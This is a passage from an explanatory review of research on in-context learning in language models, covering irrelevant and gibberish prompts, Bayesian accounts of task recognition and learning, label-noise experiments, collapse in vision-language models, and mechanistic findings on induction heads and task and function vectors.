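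The result therefore gives little information about whether the models could still follow the steps. A few combinations of model and task did well, such as GPT-4 Turbo with 76% on the stack task after 50 examples and GPT-4o with 63% on even numbers of zeros after 100. The result does show that a model can be insensitive to nonsense in one part of a prompt and fail badly when the same nonsense appears in another. Random words in worked solutions give the model a pattern for its own answer, while it can simply ignore them in the instruction. The invalid reasoning that Wang and colleagues tested was much less disruptive, probably because it was still ordinary English about the question.

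### Examples that don't exist

A prompt can also imitate in-context examples by merely referring to them. *Large Language Models are Null-Shot Learners* (2024) introduced null-shot prompting, in which the prompt tells the model to use the information in an "Examples" section that does not exist. The paper reports higher scores than with an ordinary zero-shot prompt on most of its eight datasets, though the effect differed between models.

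The paper explains the gain as a useful form of hallucination, in which the model behaves as if it had seen the missing examples. But the extra instruction could also change how long the model's answers are or how carefully it produces them. A placebo that refers to something other than examples would help separate these explanations.

### Searching for irrelevant prompts that work

*Spurious Prompts* removes the subject of the task most completely. Its prompts contain no examples, so they resemble the earlier instruction about watering ferns more than the imitations of solved cases. The researchers searched for irrelevant prompts that happened to raise accuracy, rather than picking them by hand.

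The researchers asked one model, Qwen3.5-27B, to write 24 prompts that neither named nor hinted at the subject of the task. A filter then rejected any that contained a forbidden word, such as "number", "equation" or "calculate" for mathematics. Prompts for medicine could not mention patients or treatment. The researchers tested the remaining prompts on training questions, kept the best five, and had the model write 24 variations on them. After three such rounds, they chose the winner on separate validation questions and measured its accuracy on new ones, so that a lucky result during selection would not inflate the final score.

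One winning prompt for school mathematics casts the model as an archivist who burns a scroll until only one symbol survives. Another, for harder mathematics, describes a baker kneading dough before dawn. The researchers compared such prompts with seven generic techniques, such as asking for step-by-step reasoning, and with PromptWizard, whose prompts could refer to the task. The table gives average accuracy over seven benchmarks. The last column shows results for a single irrelevant prompt used on all seven.

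| Model | Best generic prompt | PromptWizard | Irrelevant prompt for each benchmark | One irrelevant prompt for all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 43.8% | 39.6% | 42.7% | 41.1% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 37.9% | 34.1% | 37.7% | 34.3% |
| OLMo-3-7B | 49.4% | 58.1% | 57.8% | 53.6% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 60.1% | 68.0% | 73.2% | 73.3% |

The irrelevant prompts beat both alternatives only with Qwen3.5-27B. With the two smallest models, the best generic prompt did slightly better and needed no search. With Qwen3.5-27B, the irrelevant prompts beat PromptWizard by 9 points on GSM8K and almost 13 on MATH500 (a selection of problems from MATH), but they did not beat it on OpenBookQA (a set of elementary science questions) or on the murder mysteries of MuSR.

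### What the irrelevant prompts still say

Forbidding certain words kept the subject of each task out of the prompts, but not its structure. The generator had to write prompts that made the model answer the question directly and put the answer on a final line in a set format. Many of the multiple-choice prompts also describe choosing. In one for GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, four tiles fall into a tray, only one fits the empty slot, and the model must give that tile's letter. A person who read this before a four-option question could easily work out what to do.

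To show that their prompts are unrelated to the tasks, the researchers measured the cosine similarity between the prompts and descriptions of the tasks. It was about as low as for random text, such as a request for a field note about a lighthouse lens. This confirms that the topics are different, but a prompt could still be an instruction in disguise, because a story about tiles can have the same structure as an exam question without sharing its vocabulary.

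They also removed most of the story. In the gibberish version, between 65% and 90% of the tokens had to be meaningless strings such as "zq!7aa". The table gives GPQA results. The first three columns show accuracy, and the last three show how often the model chose option A when the aim was to make it always do so.

| Model | Accuracy, best generic prompt | Accuracy, readable irrelevant prompt | Accuracy, gibberish | Option A, direct command | Option A, readable irrelevant prompt | Option A, gibberish |
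|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 36.7% | 32.2% | 29.3% | 51.1% | 68.2% | 63.0% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 40.0% | 31.9% | 29.3% | 63.3% | 63.9% | 38.2% |
| OLMo-3-7B | 34.4% | 33.3% | 35.6% | 71.1% | 69.7% | 52.6% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 41.1% | 54.4% | 55.2% | 92.2% | 99.7% | 56.7% |

Gibberish prompts were about as accurate as readable ones. Judging by the percentages, the test probably had only 90 questions, so the difference between 54.4% and 55.2% is less than one question. The paper's comparison makes gibberish look better than it was for two models, because it understates their best scores with generic prompts. It gives these as 28.9% for Llama-3.2-1B and 25.6% for OLMo-3-7B, but generic prompts in its main results reached 40.0% and 34.4%.

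The gibberish also contained some meaningful text. The sample prompt for accuracy includes scattered readable fragments telling the model to pick one, write a single character and add no more text, and it ends with a plain request for the option letter. In their instructions to the generator, the researchers warned that a prompt of pure gibberish, without any English, would make the model fail. The experiment therefore shows that the story was unnecessary for Qwen3.5-27B's accuracy on GPQA, but not that a model can do well on gibberish alone.

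These fragments were not enough to make the model always choose option A. With Qwen3.5-27B, a readable prompt led to option A 99.7% of the time, and gibberish only 56.7%. The printed example of a readable prompt describes a cave where only the first breath leaves a visible cloud, and asks for the letter of that breath. The model evidently connected the first breath with the first option. The high score therefore suggests that the words mattered, because the model understood the metaphor and acted on it.

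More complicated aims were harder to convey with irrelevant prompts. When the required property was hard to guess, the largest model, Qwen3.5-27B, followed direct commands far better. The researchers tried to make models always answer school mathematics problems with a prime number. With Qwen3.5-27B, a direct command worked 66% of the time and a prompt about a single, indivisible object worked 15%. For numbers below 10, the direct command worked 78% of the time and the irrelevant prompt 18%.

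### The missing empty prompt

None of the main comparisons includes an empty prompt or one with only the question and the required answer format. Without a score for such a prompt, the recovered gain can't be calculated, and it isn't clear how much the archivist or the gibberish contributed. The generic techniques can't serve as this baseline because each changes how the model works through the question.

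A small experiment on MuSR with Qwen3.5-0.8B came closest to testing an empty prompt. The researchers divided a successful prompt into seven components, such as its role, its tone of voice and its prohibitions. They began with only the answer-format instruction, which scored close to chance, then at each step added whichever component gave the best result. Accuracy rose as they added a duty, a tone of voice and a role, fell when they added two more components, and rose most when they added the prohibitions last.

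The paper concludes that accuracy drops whenever any one component is missing. The experiment can't support this, because the researchers built the prompt up instead of removing components from the full version one at a time. Two of the additions lowered accuracy. The results do suggest that the form of the answer alone was not enough for this model and this benchmark. But the percentages imply a test of only 50 questions, and the irrelevant prompts averaged 59%, about the same as the 60% from a simple request to reason step by step.

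For the larger model, answer length may explain much of the gain. The researchers limited every response to 256 tokens, or roughly 190 words. A model that reasons step by step about a hard problem can easily reach that limit before it states an answer, and an unfinished answer would count as wrong. Many of the irrelevant prompts call for few words and no explanation. The gibberish prompt for GPQA calls for only one character, and Qwen3.5-27B did 22 points better with it than with a request for step-by-step reasoning.

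The results across benchmarks mostly fit this explanation. The gains over step-by-step reasoning were largest on difficult questions. All the main methods scored about 96% on OpenBookQA, whose elementary science questions usually need only a short answer. Qwen3.5-27B scored only 33% on MATH500 with step-by-step reasoning, which is suspiciously low for such a capable model. But some of the winning prompts for MATH500 ask for vivid description instead of brevity, and PromptWizard could presumably also have found prompts that led to shorter answers. The paper doesn't test the effect of the limit, though a simple way to do so would be to repeat the comparison with room for several thousand tokens.

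Answer format also explains some of the failures when the researchers tried prompts found for OLMo-3-7B on other tasks and models. Accuracy held up fairly well between the two mathematics benchmarks, with a prompt found for MATH500 reaching 84.8% on GSM8K, compared with 89.7% for a prompt found for GSM8K itself. With a prompt for MedQA, a set of multiple-choice medical questions, accuracy on GSM8K fell to 14.2% for OLMo-3-7B, 2.0% for Llama-3.2-1B and 0.1% for Qwen3.5-0.8B. Scores that low suggest that the models answered with option letters when the questions called for numbers.

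Accuracy fell less in the opposite direction. A prompt for GSM8K gave Llama-3.2-1B 37.2% on MedQA, against 40.4% with prompts found for that model and benchmark. The researchers also searched on a mixture of questions and found single prompts that worked across all seven benchmarks. The one for Qwen3.5-27B tells the model to remove all context and justification, and to give an option label or a value depending on what the question asks for. It doesn't mention an archivist or a baker.

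## Recognising a known task and learning a new one

The main explanation for these matches is that examples often just help a model identify a task it can already do, such as judging the sentiment of film reviews. Researchers call this task recognition, and it can work even when the labels are wrong. In task learning, the model has to learn from the examples a mapping it doesn't already know, such as the rule connecting "-om" with "quil", so each input needs the right label.

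### Choosing among known tasks

Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, expressed the idea of recognition mathematically. A document usually keeps to one underlying theme or structure, which they call a concept. A Wikipedia biography, for instance, typically goes from a name to a nationality and then to an occupation. To predict the next word well, a model has to infer the concept from the text so far. Xie and colleagues argue that in-context learning is the same kind of inference. After "Albert Einstein was German" and "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian", the model infers that the text gives nationalities, and completes "Marie Curie was" with "Polish".

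In their formula, the prediction is an average over all the concepts the model knows:

P(output | prompt) = ∫ P(output | concept, prompt) × P(concept | prompt) d(concept)

Each concept has its own prediction for the output, and the average gives more weight to concepts that are more probable in light of the prompt. Bayes' theorem gives these weights:

P(concept | prompt) ∝ P(prompt | concept) × P(concept)

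P(concept) is the prior, which reflects how common the concept was in training. As examples accumulate, one concept usually fits them much better than the others and dominates the average, so the model in effect selects a concept it already knows.

A list of examples doesn't look like a natural document. A biography would hardly ever jump from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi", and such jumps obscure the concept. Xie and colleagues proved that predictions still approach the best possible accuracy as the number of examples grows, as long as each example reveals more about the concept than the jumps obscure. The proof assumes that a hidden Markov model, a simple statistical process, generated the documents. They also showed that longer examples reduce the error. Both the inputs and the labels carry information about the task, so a prompt with wrong labels could still identify it.

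They tested the theory by training small models on artificial documents generated from five concepts. Accuracy rose with the number and length of the examples. Adding examples stopped helping when the training documents all came from one concept or the prompts followed concepts absent from training. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) extended the Bayesian account from such toy settings to large language models.

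### A worked example with two tasks

Suppose a model has learned two tasks that fit a prompt of labelled film reviews. In ordinary sentiment, praise is labelled "positive", and in reversed sentiment, it is labelled "negative". Before any labels appear, the model gives ordinary sentiment 999 times the probability of reversed sentiment. It also puts the probability that a label follows the true rule at 90%.

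A right label then has a probability of 0.9 under ordinary sentiment and 0.1 under reversed sentiment, so it multiplies the odds in favour of ordinary sentiment by 9, while a wrong label divides them by 9. After eight right and eight wrong labels, the effects cancel and the odds are still 999 to 1. The model still classifies sentiment in the ordinary way, as it would if it had ignored the labels, even though each label changed the odds.

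When the labels are consistently reversed, by contrast, each one multiplies the odds for reversed sentiment by 9, and four are enough to overcome the initial preference. The last column gives the probability of the label "positive" for a new review that is clearly favourable.

| Reversed labels in the prompt | Odds, reversed to ordinary | Probability of the reversed task | Probability of "positive" |
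|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 999 | 0.1% | 90% |
| 1 | 9 to 999 | 0.9% | 89% |
| 2 | 81 to 999 | 7.5% | 84% |
| 3 | 729 to 999 | 42% | 56% |
| 4 | 6,561 to 999 | 87% | 21% |
| 5 | 59,049 to 999 | 98% | 11% |

But random labels don't usually split so evenly. If coin tosses choose 16 labels, exactly eight are right only about 20% of the time. In about 23% of prompts, wrong labels outnumber right ones by at least four, and this model would then reverse its answers. Its average accuracy on clear reviews would fall by about 23 points, far more than the 0 to 5 points by which random labels lowered most models' accuracy in the experiments by Min and colleagues.

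To match those results, the model would have to treat labels as weaker evidence. If it treated them as following the true rule only 60% of the time, each wrong label would multiply the odds by just 1.5, and ordinary sentiment would remain more likely even if all sixteen labels were wrong. The Bayesian account is therefore compatible with small losses from random labels, but it predicts them only with an added assumption about how much weight the model gives each label.

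### What the account leaves open

The Bayesian account's predictions also depend on which tasks the model considers. Suppose a third task is possible, in which a coin toss decides every label. Eight right and eight wrong labels are about 3,500 times as probable under that task as under ordinary sentiment. A Bayesian model would therefore guess at random unless its prior for random labels was thousands of times lower than its prior for ordinary sentiment. Such a large difference is plausible because people rarely label reviews at random, but the theory doesn't determine how large it should be. With enough freedom to choose the priors, a researcher could make the account fit almost any result after the fact.

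The account also doesn't explain why models with similar training results differ in how well they use examples. In one test by Xie and colleagues, a 16-layer model predicted ordinary text as well as a 12-layer one and scored 84.7% with examples, against 81.2%, a difference within the margin of error. The difference is clearer for an LSTM, an older type of network, which predicted ordinary text slightly less well than both but scored 95.8%. Xie and colleagues leave the effects of model size and architecture as open questions, since their theory covers only the training data.

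The order of the examples is another problem. In the film-review calculation, the sixteen labels give the same odds in any order. But when Xie and colleagues tried four examples in all 24 possible orders, the accuracy of their small model varied by 10 to 40 points.

A model could never select a task with a prior probability of zero, because multiplying zero by any amount of evidence still gives zero. Tong, Zeng and Zhang (2026), in *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach*, point out that a model that works this way can only mix the answers of tasks it already knows, however many examples it gets. They suggest that a model could still complete an unfamiliar task by breaking it into familiar steps. Something similar may explain how a model can learn to answer "quil" and "zorp". It has never seen that rule, but it has probably seen many texts in which an arbitrary name stands for a group of similar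 things.

### Tests that require the content of examples

Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, designed an experiment to separate recognition from learning. They tested versions of GPT-3, LLaMA and OPT, with 350 million to 175 billion parameters, on 16 classification datasets. One set of prompts paired inputs with random labels from the task's usual set, so the model could recognise the task but could not learn it from the pairings. Another used numbers, letters or symbols as labels and gave no description of the task, so the model had to learn from the pairings which label went with which class. Because even "0" had some association with "negative", the researchers reassigned these labels to classes at random for every test question.

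With random labels, accuracy was about the same at every model size and with any number of examples. Even the smallest GPT-3 model, given eight examples, was about 10 points above guessing. With arbitrary labels, accuracy rose steeply as models grew, and more examples helped large models but hardly helped small ones. With 16 examples, the largest GPT-3 and OPT models did about as well with arbitrary labels as with ordinary, correct ones. The improvement was smaller on a harder task, judging whether one sentence follows from another.

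The performance gap between correct and random labels therefore widened with scale. It was insignificant for small models given eight examples, which agrees with the results of Min and colleagues, who mostly tested models of up to 13 billion parameters. Larger models benefited more from correct labels, so random labels recovered less of the gain.

The tests don't perfectly separate the two abilities. A model that can learn from pairings may also pick up accidental patterns in random labels, and its random-label score would then understate how well it recognises the task. The random-label prompts also kept natural wording that hinted at the task. Pan and colleagues add that learning an arbitrary label might be an advanced form of recognition, in which the model connects the examples with concepts from its training.

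*Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (Wei et al., 2023) reports a similar effect of scale with reversed labels. Small models mostly kept giving the ordinary answers. Large models often followed the reversed labels, although they had presumably learned the ordinary meanings even better in training. The ability to use unrelated labels such as "foo" and "bar" also appeared mainly in large models. Training models to follow instructions strengthened their reliance on the usual meanings of labels more than their ability to learn new ones. In the Bayesian example, such training would be like raising the initial odds above 999 to 1.

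In *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning*, Kossen and colleagues (2024) looked at the probabilities that models gave to each answer, which can shift even when the chosen answer stays the same. These probabilities almost always depended on the labels in the prompt, and models could learn tasks that were new to them. But the models had trouble fully overcoming preferences from their training, whereas a conventional learning algorithm would eventually follow the examples if there were enough of them. The models also didn't give equal weight to everything in the prompt.

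The model may not need examples that resemble the question to recognise the task. *Unveiling In-Context Learning* (2024) distinguishes similarity of meaning from similarity of wording. If a review despises a show "for its lack of originality", a complaint about derivative content is close in meaning, while praise for the show "despite its lack of originality" is close in wording but has the opposite label. The researchers checked whether the model's internal processing of the label brought up words associated with the task. It did so without any similar examples on film reviews, world capitals and a reasoning task about coloured objects. They then added similar examples for two other tasks, sorting questions by type and identifying emotions, and concluded that recognition depended on the task rather than on similarity. Similar examples could still improve the answers in other ways, since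 recognising a task doesn't guarantee doing it well.

Recognition and learning may interfere with each other. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, tracked both abilities during training and found that they competed. Stronger competition was associated with worse in-context learning. The researchers also combined two small models to make better use of both abilities, and the combination outperformed a model more than twice as large.

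### Pictures that contradict expectations

Two studies from 2026 applied these tests to vision-language models, which take images as well as text. In *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave models edited pictures, such as one of a peacock with three legs. When asked how many legs are visible, models often answer "2", the usual number for a bird. The in-context examples were other pictures with correct answers, including some of animals with unusual numbers of legs. The researchers ran similar tests on colours, shapes, directions and positions.

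With 16 examples, Qwen3-VL 235B became 27.2 points more accurate on pictures that contradicted expectations, but only 2.9 points more accurate on ordinary ones. The 32-billion-parameter version gained 15.1 points on the unusual pictures and lost 1.6 on ordinary ones. If the examples had mainly taught the answer format, accuracy should have risen on both kinds of picture. The gains for the 4- and 8-billion-parameter versions were smaller and less concentrated on the unusual pictures.

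In a separate test on simple drawings, where the models had no strong expectation to overcome, the researchers shuffled the labels of 32 examples. Qwen3-VL 235B's score fell from 81.1% with no examples to 57.5% with the shuffled labels, while the 2-billion-parameter version's score barely changed, from 63.7% to 63.4%. The smaller model was more robust to wrong labels, but apparently only because it made little use of the labels it was given.

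For the leg-counting task, Wang and colleagues also tried several kinds of imitation with Qwen3-VL 32B. The last column gives the recovered gain, calculated from their scores.

| Sixteen examples in the prompt | Accuracy | Recovered gain |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.1% | – |
| Counting animal legs | 54.4% | 100% |
| Counting animal legs, all question text removed | 38.9% | 30% |
| Counting animal legs, blank images | 28.4% | −17% |
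| Counting simple shapes | 43.5% | 51% |
| Colours of animals | 34.6% | 11% |
| Colours of simple shapes | 20.2% | −53% |
| Colours from a mixture of images | 27.1% | −22% |
| Shapes of traffic signs | 25.2% | −31% |

Examples with blank images kept the layout, the questions and the answers, but the model did worse with them than with no examples. Examples from a different task also made it do worse, except for those that involved naming the colours of animals, which helped slightly. The examples that recovered half of the gain, which the paper calls "unrelated", had different pictures but still asked the model to count. These figures cover one model and one task, and scores varied considerably with the choice of examples. Even so, the look of the prompt probably didn't produce most of the benefit.

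But the examples don't seem to have taught the model to count. In tests with pictures of 8 to 16 simple shapes, examples improved the answers for some numbers and made them worse for others. Wang and colleagues conclude that examples can lead a model to use a reliable ability it already has, but don't consistently improve a weak one. For the peacock, the model can either recall how many legs birds usually have or count the legs in the picture, and the examples make it more likely to count.

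This is recognition in the Bayesian sense, because the model chooses between two tasks it can already do. But the choice depends on which answer is paired with each picture. An ordinary two-legged parrot labelled "2" fits both recalling and counting, while a five-legged dog labelled "5" fits only counting. Pan and colleagues define recognition as independent of the pairings, which works when only one familiar task fits the prompt. When several fit, the pairings can determine which one the model uses.

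### Models that break down as examples accumulate

In *In-Context Collapse in Vision-Language Models and How to Mitigate it?*, Rostami (2026) compared ordinary and arbitrary labels in 11 open vision-language models. Each task had four classes, so guessing would score 25%. A model could name an airplane without using the examples when the labels were ordinary, but it had to learn from the examples which class an arbitrary label such as "alpha" referred to. The table shows results for seven of the models on natural photographs. For the scores with examples, the Qwen2-VL models were given 16 examples and the others eight.

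| Model | Ordinary labels, no examples | Ordinary labels, with examples | Arbitrary labels, no examples | Arbitrary labels, with examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-2B | 94% | 44% | 28% | 35% |
| SmolVLM-2B | 80% | 73% | 28% | 31% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 92% | 64% | 28% | 32% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 96% | 79% | 32% | 80% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 96% | 96% | 24% | 61% |
| LLaVA-1.6-Mistral-7B | 84% | 25% | 16% | 16% |
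| Llama-3.2-11B | 84% | 24% | 28% | 16% |

Correct examples made several models much worse at a task they could already do, an effect Rostami calls in-context collapse. Only the two 7-billion-parameter Qwen models learned the arbitrary labels. SmolVLM-2B remained fairly accurate with ordinary labels but learned almost nothing from the examples, so a stable score isn't evidence that a model uses its examples.

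In the models that failed to learn, shuffling the ordinary labels made little difference. For Qwen2-VL-2B, this was because it copied labels, not because it recognised the task and ignored them. After a single example, 83% of its answers repeated that example's label, and its accuracy on photographs fell from 94% to 43%. A model that copies the last label will do about equally badly whether the labels are right or wrong, so a model unaffected by wrong labels may have recognised the task or may be failing badly at it.

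Rostami attributes these differences to how developers trained the models rather than to their size. Comparing model families supports this, since the largest open model collapsed and learned nothing. Within the Qwen families, though, only the larger versions learned, so size may still matter when the training is similar. The individual scores are also rough because each condition had about 25 test images. When models had arbitrary labels and no examples, and so could only guess, their scores ranged from 8% to 50% across the full set of tests.

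Four commercial models learned arbitrary labels, reaching 50% to 89% accuracy with eight examples. But on ordinary labels, one of them, Claude Sonnet 4.5, fell from 88% to 12% after four examples, then partly recovered. The drop was measured in a single run on at most 40 images. It might be partly due to how Sonnet phrased its answers, because Rostami asked the commercial models for one-word answers in the arbitrary-label test but apparently not in the ordinary-label test.

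### Examples that identify one task

Correct examples can also fail because they fit too many tasks. Tong and colleagues illustrate this with a prompt about cities.

```
Japan -> Tokyo
France -> Paris
USA ->
```

Both examples fit "country to capital" and "country to largest city" equally well. In Bayesian terms, each example multiplies the odds between these tasks by 1, so a hundred more like them would leave the odds unchanged. Pairing Australia with Sydney and Turkey with Istanbul would rule out "country to capital" and point to New York as the answer.

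One test of this idea used prompts that paired countries with sports. In the ambiguous examples, several rules could explain how the sport was related to the country, while the identifying examples used a distinctive national or traditional sport. Qwen3-30B answered 16.4% of the questions correctly with eight ambiguous examples and 55.9% with eight identifying ones. Qwen3-235B scored 20.2% and 60.2%. The more informative examples therefore raised accuracy by about 40 points, compared with about 4 points from using a model with almost eight times as many parameters.

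The layout was the same in both conditions, so it can't explain the difference. However, the identifying examples may also have resembled the correct answers more closely, if those answers were mostly traditional sports too. The comparison doesn't include a score for a prompt without examples, so it isn't clear whether the ambiguous examples helped or hurt performance.

In another test, Tong and colleagues gave Qwen3-235B addition problems with the wrong symbol. When every example used "×" but gave the sum, the model's probabilities for the correct digits settled as it saw more examples. When the symbol varied between "×", "/" and "−", the probabilities still fluctuated with as many as 50 examples. A wrong symbol may be easier to interpret when it is consistent, because the model has to work it out only once. The test used a single addition problem, so it is mainly an illustration.

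### How many examples a description is worth

A written description can also identify a task. Nguyen, Jiang and Kong (2026), in *Is a Description Worth a Thousand Demonstrations?*, measured a description's value as the number of extra examples that would reduce the error by the same amount. If 4 examples and a description give the same error as 14 examples alone, the description is worth 10 examples.

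They first calculated this for an ideal Bayesian predictor that has to find five unknown numbers linking inputs to outputs. A very specific and fully reliable description was worth about 106 examples. If there was a 10% chance that the description belonged to another task, it was worth fewer than five, however specific it was, because the predictor had no examples to check it against. After 100 examples, the same unreliable description was worth another 83.5 examples, because the examples already seen helped the predictor judge whether to trust it.

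The researchers then tested six language models, released between 2025 and 2026, on a simpler problem. The model saw a few numbers scattered around an unknown average and had to predict the next one. The description gave an estimate of the average and stated how precise it was. If the description is as precise as c examples, and the prompt contains n examples, the best prediction is

(c × described average + n × average of the examples) ÷ (c + n)

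If a description is as precise as 36 examples and is given alongside four actual examples, it should get 90% of the weight. Without step-by-step reasoning, every model made far too little use of the description, getting less than a third of its ideal value. With reasoning, four of the six models came very close to the ideal predictions.

In another test, the prompt stated a 10% chance that the description was wrong. An ideal predictor would rely on the description less when the examples contradicted it, which made the description worth about five examples on average. With reasoning, GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.6 matched this value. Without reasoning, the description was worth about one example to them, little better than for a predictor that never checked the description against the examples.

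These are small numerical problems with the precision and reliability written out, so the results may not apply to ordinary instructions. But they show that the same model can be close to Bayesian or far from it, depending on whether it reasons before answering. Most of the earlier tests of random and arbitrary labels asked for an immediate answer, so they may underestimate how well current models can use examples when allowed to reason first.

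Nguyen and colleagues also suggest reasons why a description might have little effect. It may contain little information about the task or seem unreliable, the examples may already provide the same information, or the model may fail to use it. In the tests by Webson and Pavlick, for instance, the correct examples may have made proper instructions redundant.

### Why insensitivity to labels does not carry over

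The film-review calculation shows why one model can respond very differently to the same kind of label error. If "alpha" and "beta" replace "positive" and "negative", both ways of pairing labels with sentiments are equally likely at first, so the odds start at 1 to 1 instead of 999 to 1. Assuming the model still treats each label as 90% likely to be right, one right label raises the probability of the correct pairing to 90%, and two raise it to 99%. Eight right and eight wrong labels bring it back to 50%, and the model can only guess. With the familiar labels, the same sixteen examples would have left its answers unchanged, so a test on a familiar task can understate how much the model relies on labels in other tasks.

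Another reason not to rely on results from a small model is that it may barely use the pairings between inputs and labels that a larger model relies on. Shuffling the labels did not affect Qwen3-VL 2B, which barely used the pairings, but the 235-billion-parameter version used them and lost more than 20 points. Size alone can't predict the outcome either, since Llama-3.2-11B failed to learn arbitrary labels that smaller Qwen models learned. Researchers therefore have to test the effect of the labels directly for a new model or an unfamiliar task.

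## How models process examples internally

Two prompts can lead a model to the same answers in different ways. A model that classifies film reviews equally well after correct and random labels may have ignored the labels both times, or it may have followed the correct labels and relied on what it already knew when they were random. Accuracy alone doesn't show which happened, but researchers can alter the computation between the prompt and the answer and see what changes.

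### Hidden states and attention

Nearly all the models in these experiments are transformers, which process a prompt in a series of layers. At every layer, each token has a hidden state, a long list of numbers (a vector) that at first represents only the token itself. Components called attention heads add information from the hidden states of earlier tokens. Each head divides its attention among the tokens in shares that add up to 1. The rest of the layer processes each token separately. The model computes its answer from the hidden state of the last token, such as the arrow after "The final scene alone is worth the ticket", so the examples can affect the answer only through attention.

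Researchers can test how a model moves information between tokens in two ways. They can block attention from some tokens to others, and if the answers get worse, the model was using that route. They can also run the model on two prompts that differ in one respect and copy part of its internal state (an activation) from one run into the other. If copying the output of one attention head also carries over the change in the answer, that head passed on the relevant information.

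Both tests need controls. Blocking can put a model in a state unlike any that occurred in training, so researchers compare the result with blocking random heads or tokens. Copying too much makes the copying test uninformative. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* includes a proof that if two prompts differ only in their labels, copying everything that the label tokens pass on, at every layer, must reproduce the other prompt's answer in any transformer, even one with random weights.

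### Induction heads and label words

An early account of in-context learning came from Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*. An induction head continues a pattern that appeared earlier in the text. If token A came before token B, and A appears again, the head makes B more likely:

[A][B] … [A] → [B]

Induction, the copying of a pattern from earlier in the text, takes two attention heads. One adds to each token's hidden state a record of the token before it. The other, called the induction head, uses these records to find the token that followed the current token when it last appeared, and copies it. After "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", induction heads make "sat on the mat" a more likely continuation.

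An induction head copies content from particular examples, whether or not that content makes sense. At the final arrow of a film-review prompt, it could attend to the words that followed the earlier arrows and make "positive" and "negative" more likely. If the labels were "marble" and "canoe", it would make those more likely in the same way. This may partly explain why models give so much probability to whatever labels the prompt contains. But matching arrows alone can't determine which label is right for the final review.

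Olsson and colleagues studied 34 models and suggested that induction heads might explain most in-context learning. They had strong causal evidence for small models without the layers that process each token separately, but mostly correlations for large ones. They measured in-context learning by how much better models predicted the 500th token of a text than the 50th, rather than by accuracy on a task with examples. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) reports a more direct test on artificial sequences. Switching off the induction heads reduced the performance of models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters to chance, and severely weakened a 3-billion-parameter model. Switching off the same number of other heads had little effect.

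Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Label Words are Anchors*, proposed that the hidden state of a label word gathers information from the text before it in the early layers, and that the last token of the prompt draws on the labels in later layers. They tested GPT2-XL and GPT-J on four classification tasks, with one example per class. Stopping the labels from attending to earlier text in the first five layers changed many of the models' answers. Doing the same in the last five layers, or to randomly chosen non-label words, changed few answers.

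They then saved the hidden states of the labels and the formatting words, and discarded the rest of the examples. GPT-J averaged 56.8% with the full examples, 55.6% with the saved states, and 40.8% with only the text of the labels and formatting. The saved states kept most of what the full examples added to the bare text. GPT2-XL scored 51.9%, 45.0% and 38.8%, so its saved states kept about half. Other words can also hold useful information. When the researchers saved the states of 20 random sets of non-label words along with the formatting, the set that best preserved GPT-J's original answers scored 52.3%. The states at label words could hold both the content of each example and the identity of the task, and this test doesn't separate the two.

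### Task vectors and function vectors

Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, found that a single hidden state could replace a set of examples. They gave a model examples such as "Apple → Red" and "Lime → Green", followed by a dummy question, "Plum →". They took the hidden state of the last arrow at a middle layer and inserted it at the same layer while the model processed only "Corn →". Across 18 simple tasks, models kept about 80% to 90% of the accuracy they had with ordinary examples. With no examples, they reached only 10% to 20% of that accuracy.

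The inserted vector could also override examples in the prompt. When the examples showed how to pick the last item in a list, the model did so 95% of the time. When a vector for picking the first item was inserted with the same examples, the model picked the first item 78% of the time. Vectors from different examples of the same task were similar, which suggests that they mainly encode which task to do. In some cases, the words most closely associated with a vector described the task, such as "English" for translation from French, even though the word was not in the prompt.

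In *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, Todd, Li and colleagues (2023) traced this kind of signal to a small number of attention heads. They ran models on examples with shuffled answers and replaced the output of one head at a time with its average output on correct examples. They selected the heads that did most to restore the right answer (ten in GPT-J) and summed their average outputs to make a function vector. The table shows accuracy on six tasks, including antonyms, plurals and capital cities.

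| Prompt | GPT-J | GPT-J with vector | Llama 2 70B | Llama 2 70B with vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Examples with shuffled answers | 39.1% | 90.8% | 52.3% | 96.5% |
| No examples | 5.5% | 57.5% | 8.2% | 83.8% |

Todd and colleagues kept only questions that the model had answered correctly with ten real examples, so real examples would score 100%. Shuffled examples therefore recovered 36% of the gain in GPT-J and 48% in Llama 2 70B. This selection favours real examples, so these shares are probably too low. They are also much lower than the usual result for random labels on sentiment tasks, perhaps because a shuffled list of words and antonyms makes the task less clear.

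The vector worked better with the shuffled examples than with none. Shuffled examples can apparently supply something the vector lacks, probably the form of the answer, while the vector identifies the task. The vector also did more than make certain output words likelier, because vectors that Todd and colleagues built to favour the same words were not enough to reproduce its effect.

Two later papers describe these vectors differently. *Scaling sparse feature circuit finding for in-context learning* (2025) calls task vectors abstract because they appear to be independent of specific examples. *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) conjectures that a task vector is a weighted sum of the examples in the prompt. The two descriptions are compatible if the sum mostly cancels out what is particular to each example.

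Function vectors also cast doubt on the idea that in-context learning depends mainly on induction heads. In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025), switching off one group of heads at a time indicated that it depends mainly on the heads that produce function vectors. Few heads belonged to both groups, but heads in one group tended to score fairly high on the measure for the other. The groups may therefore be related, and the paper suggests that some function-vector heads were induction heads earlier in training.

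### What template words store

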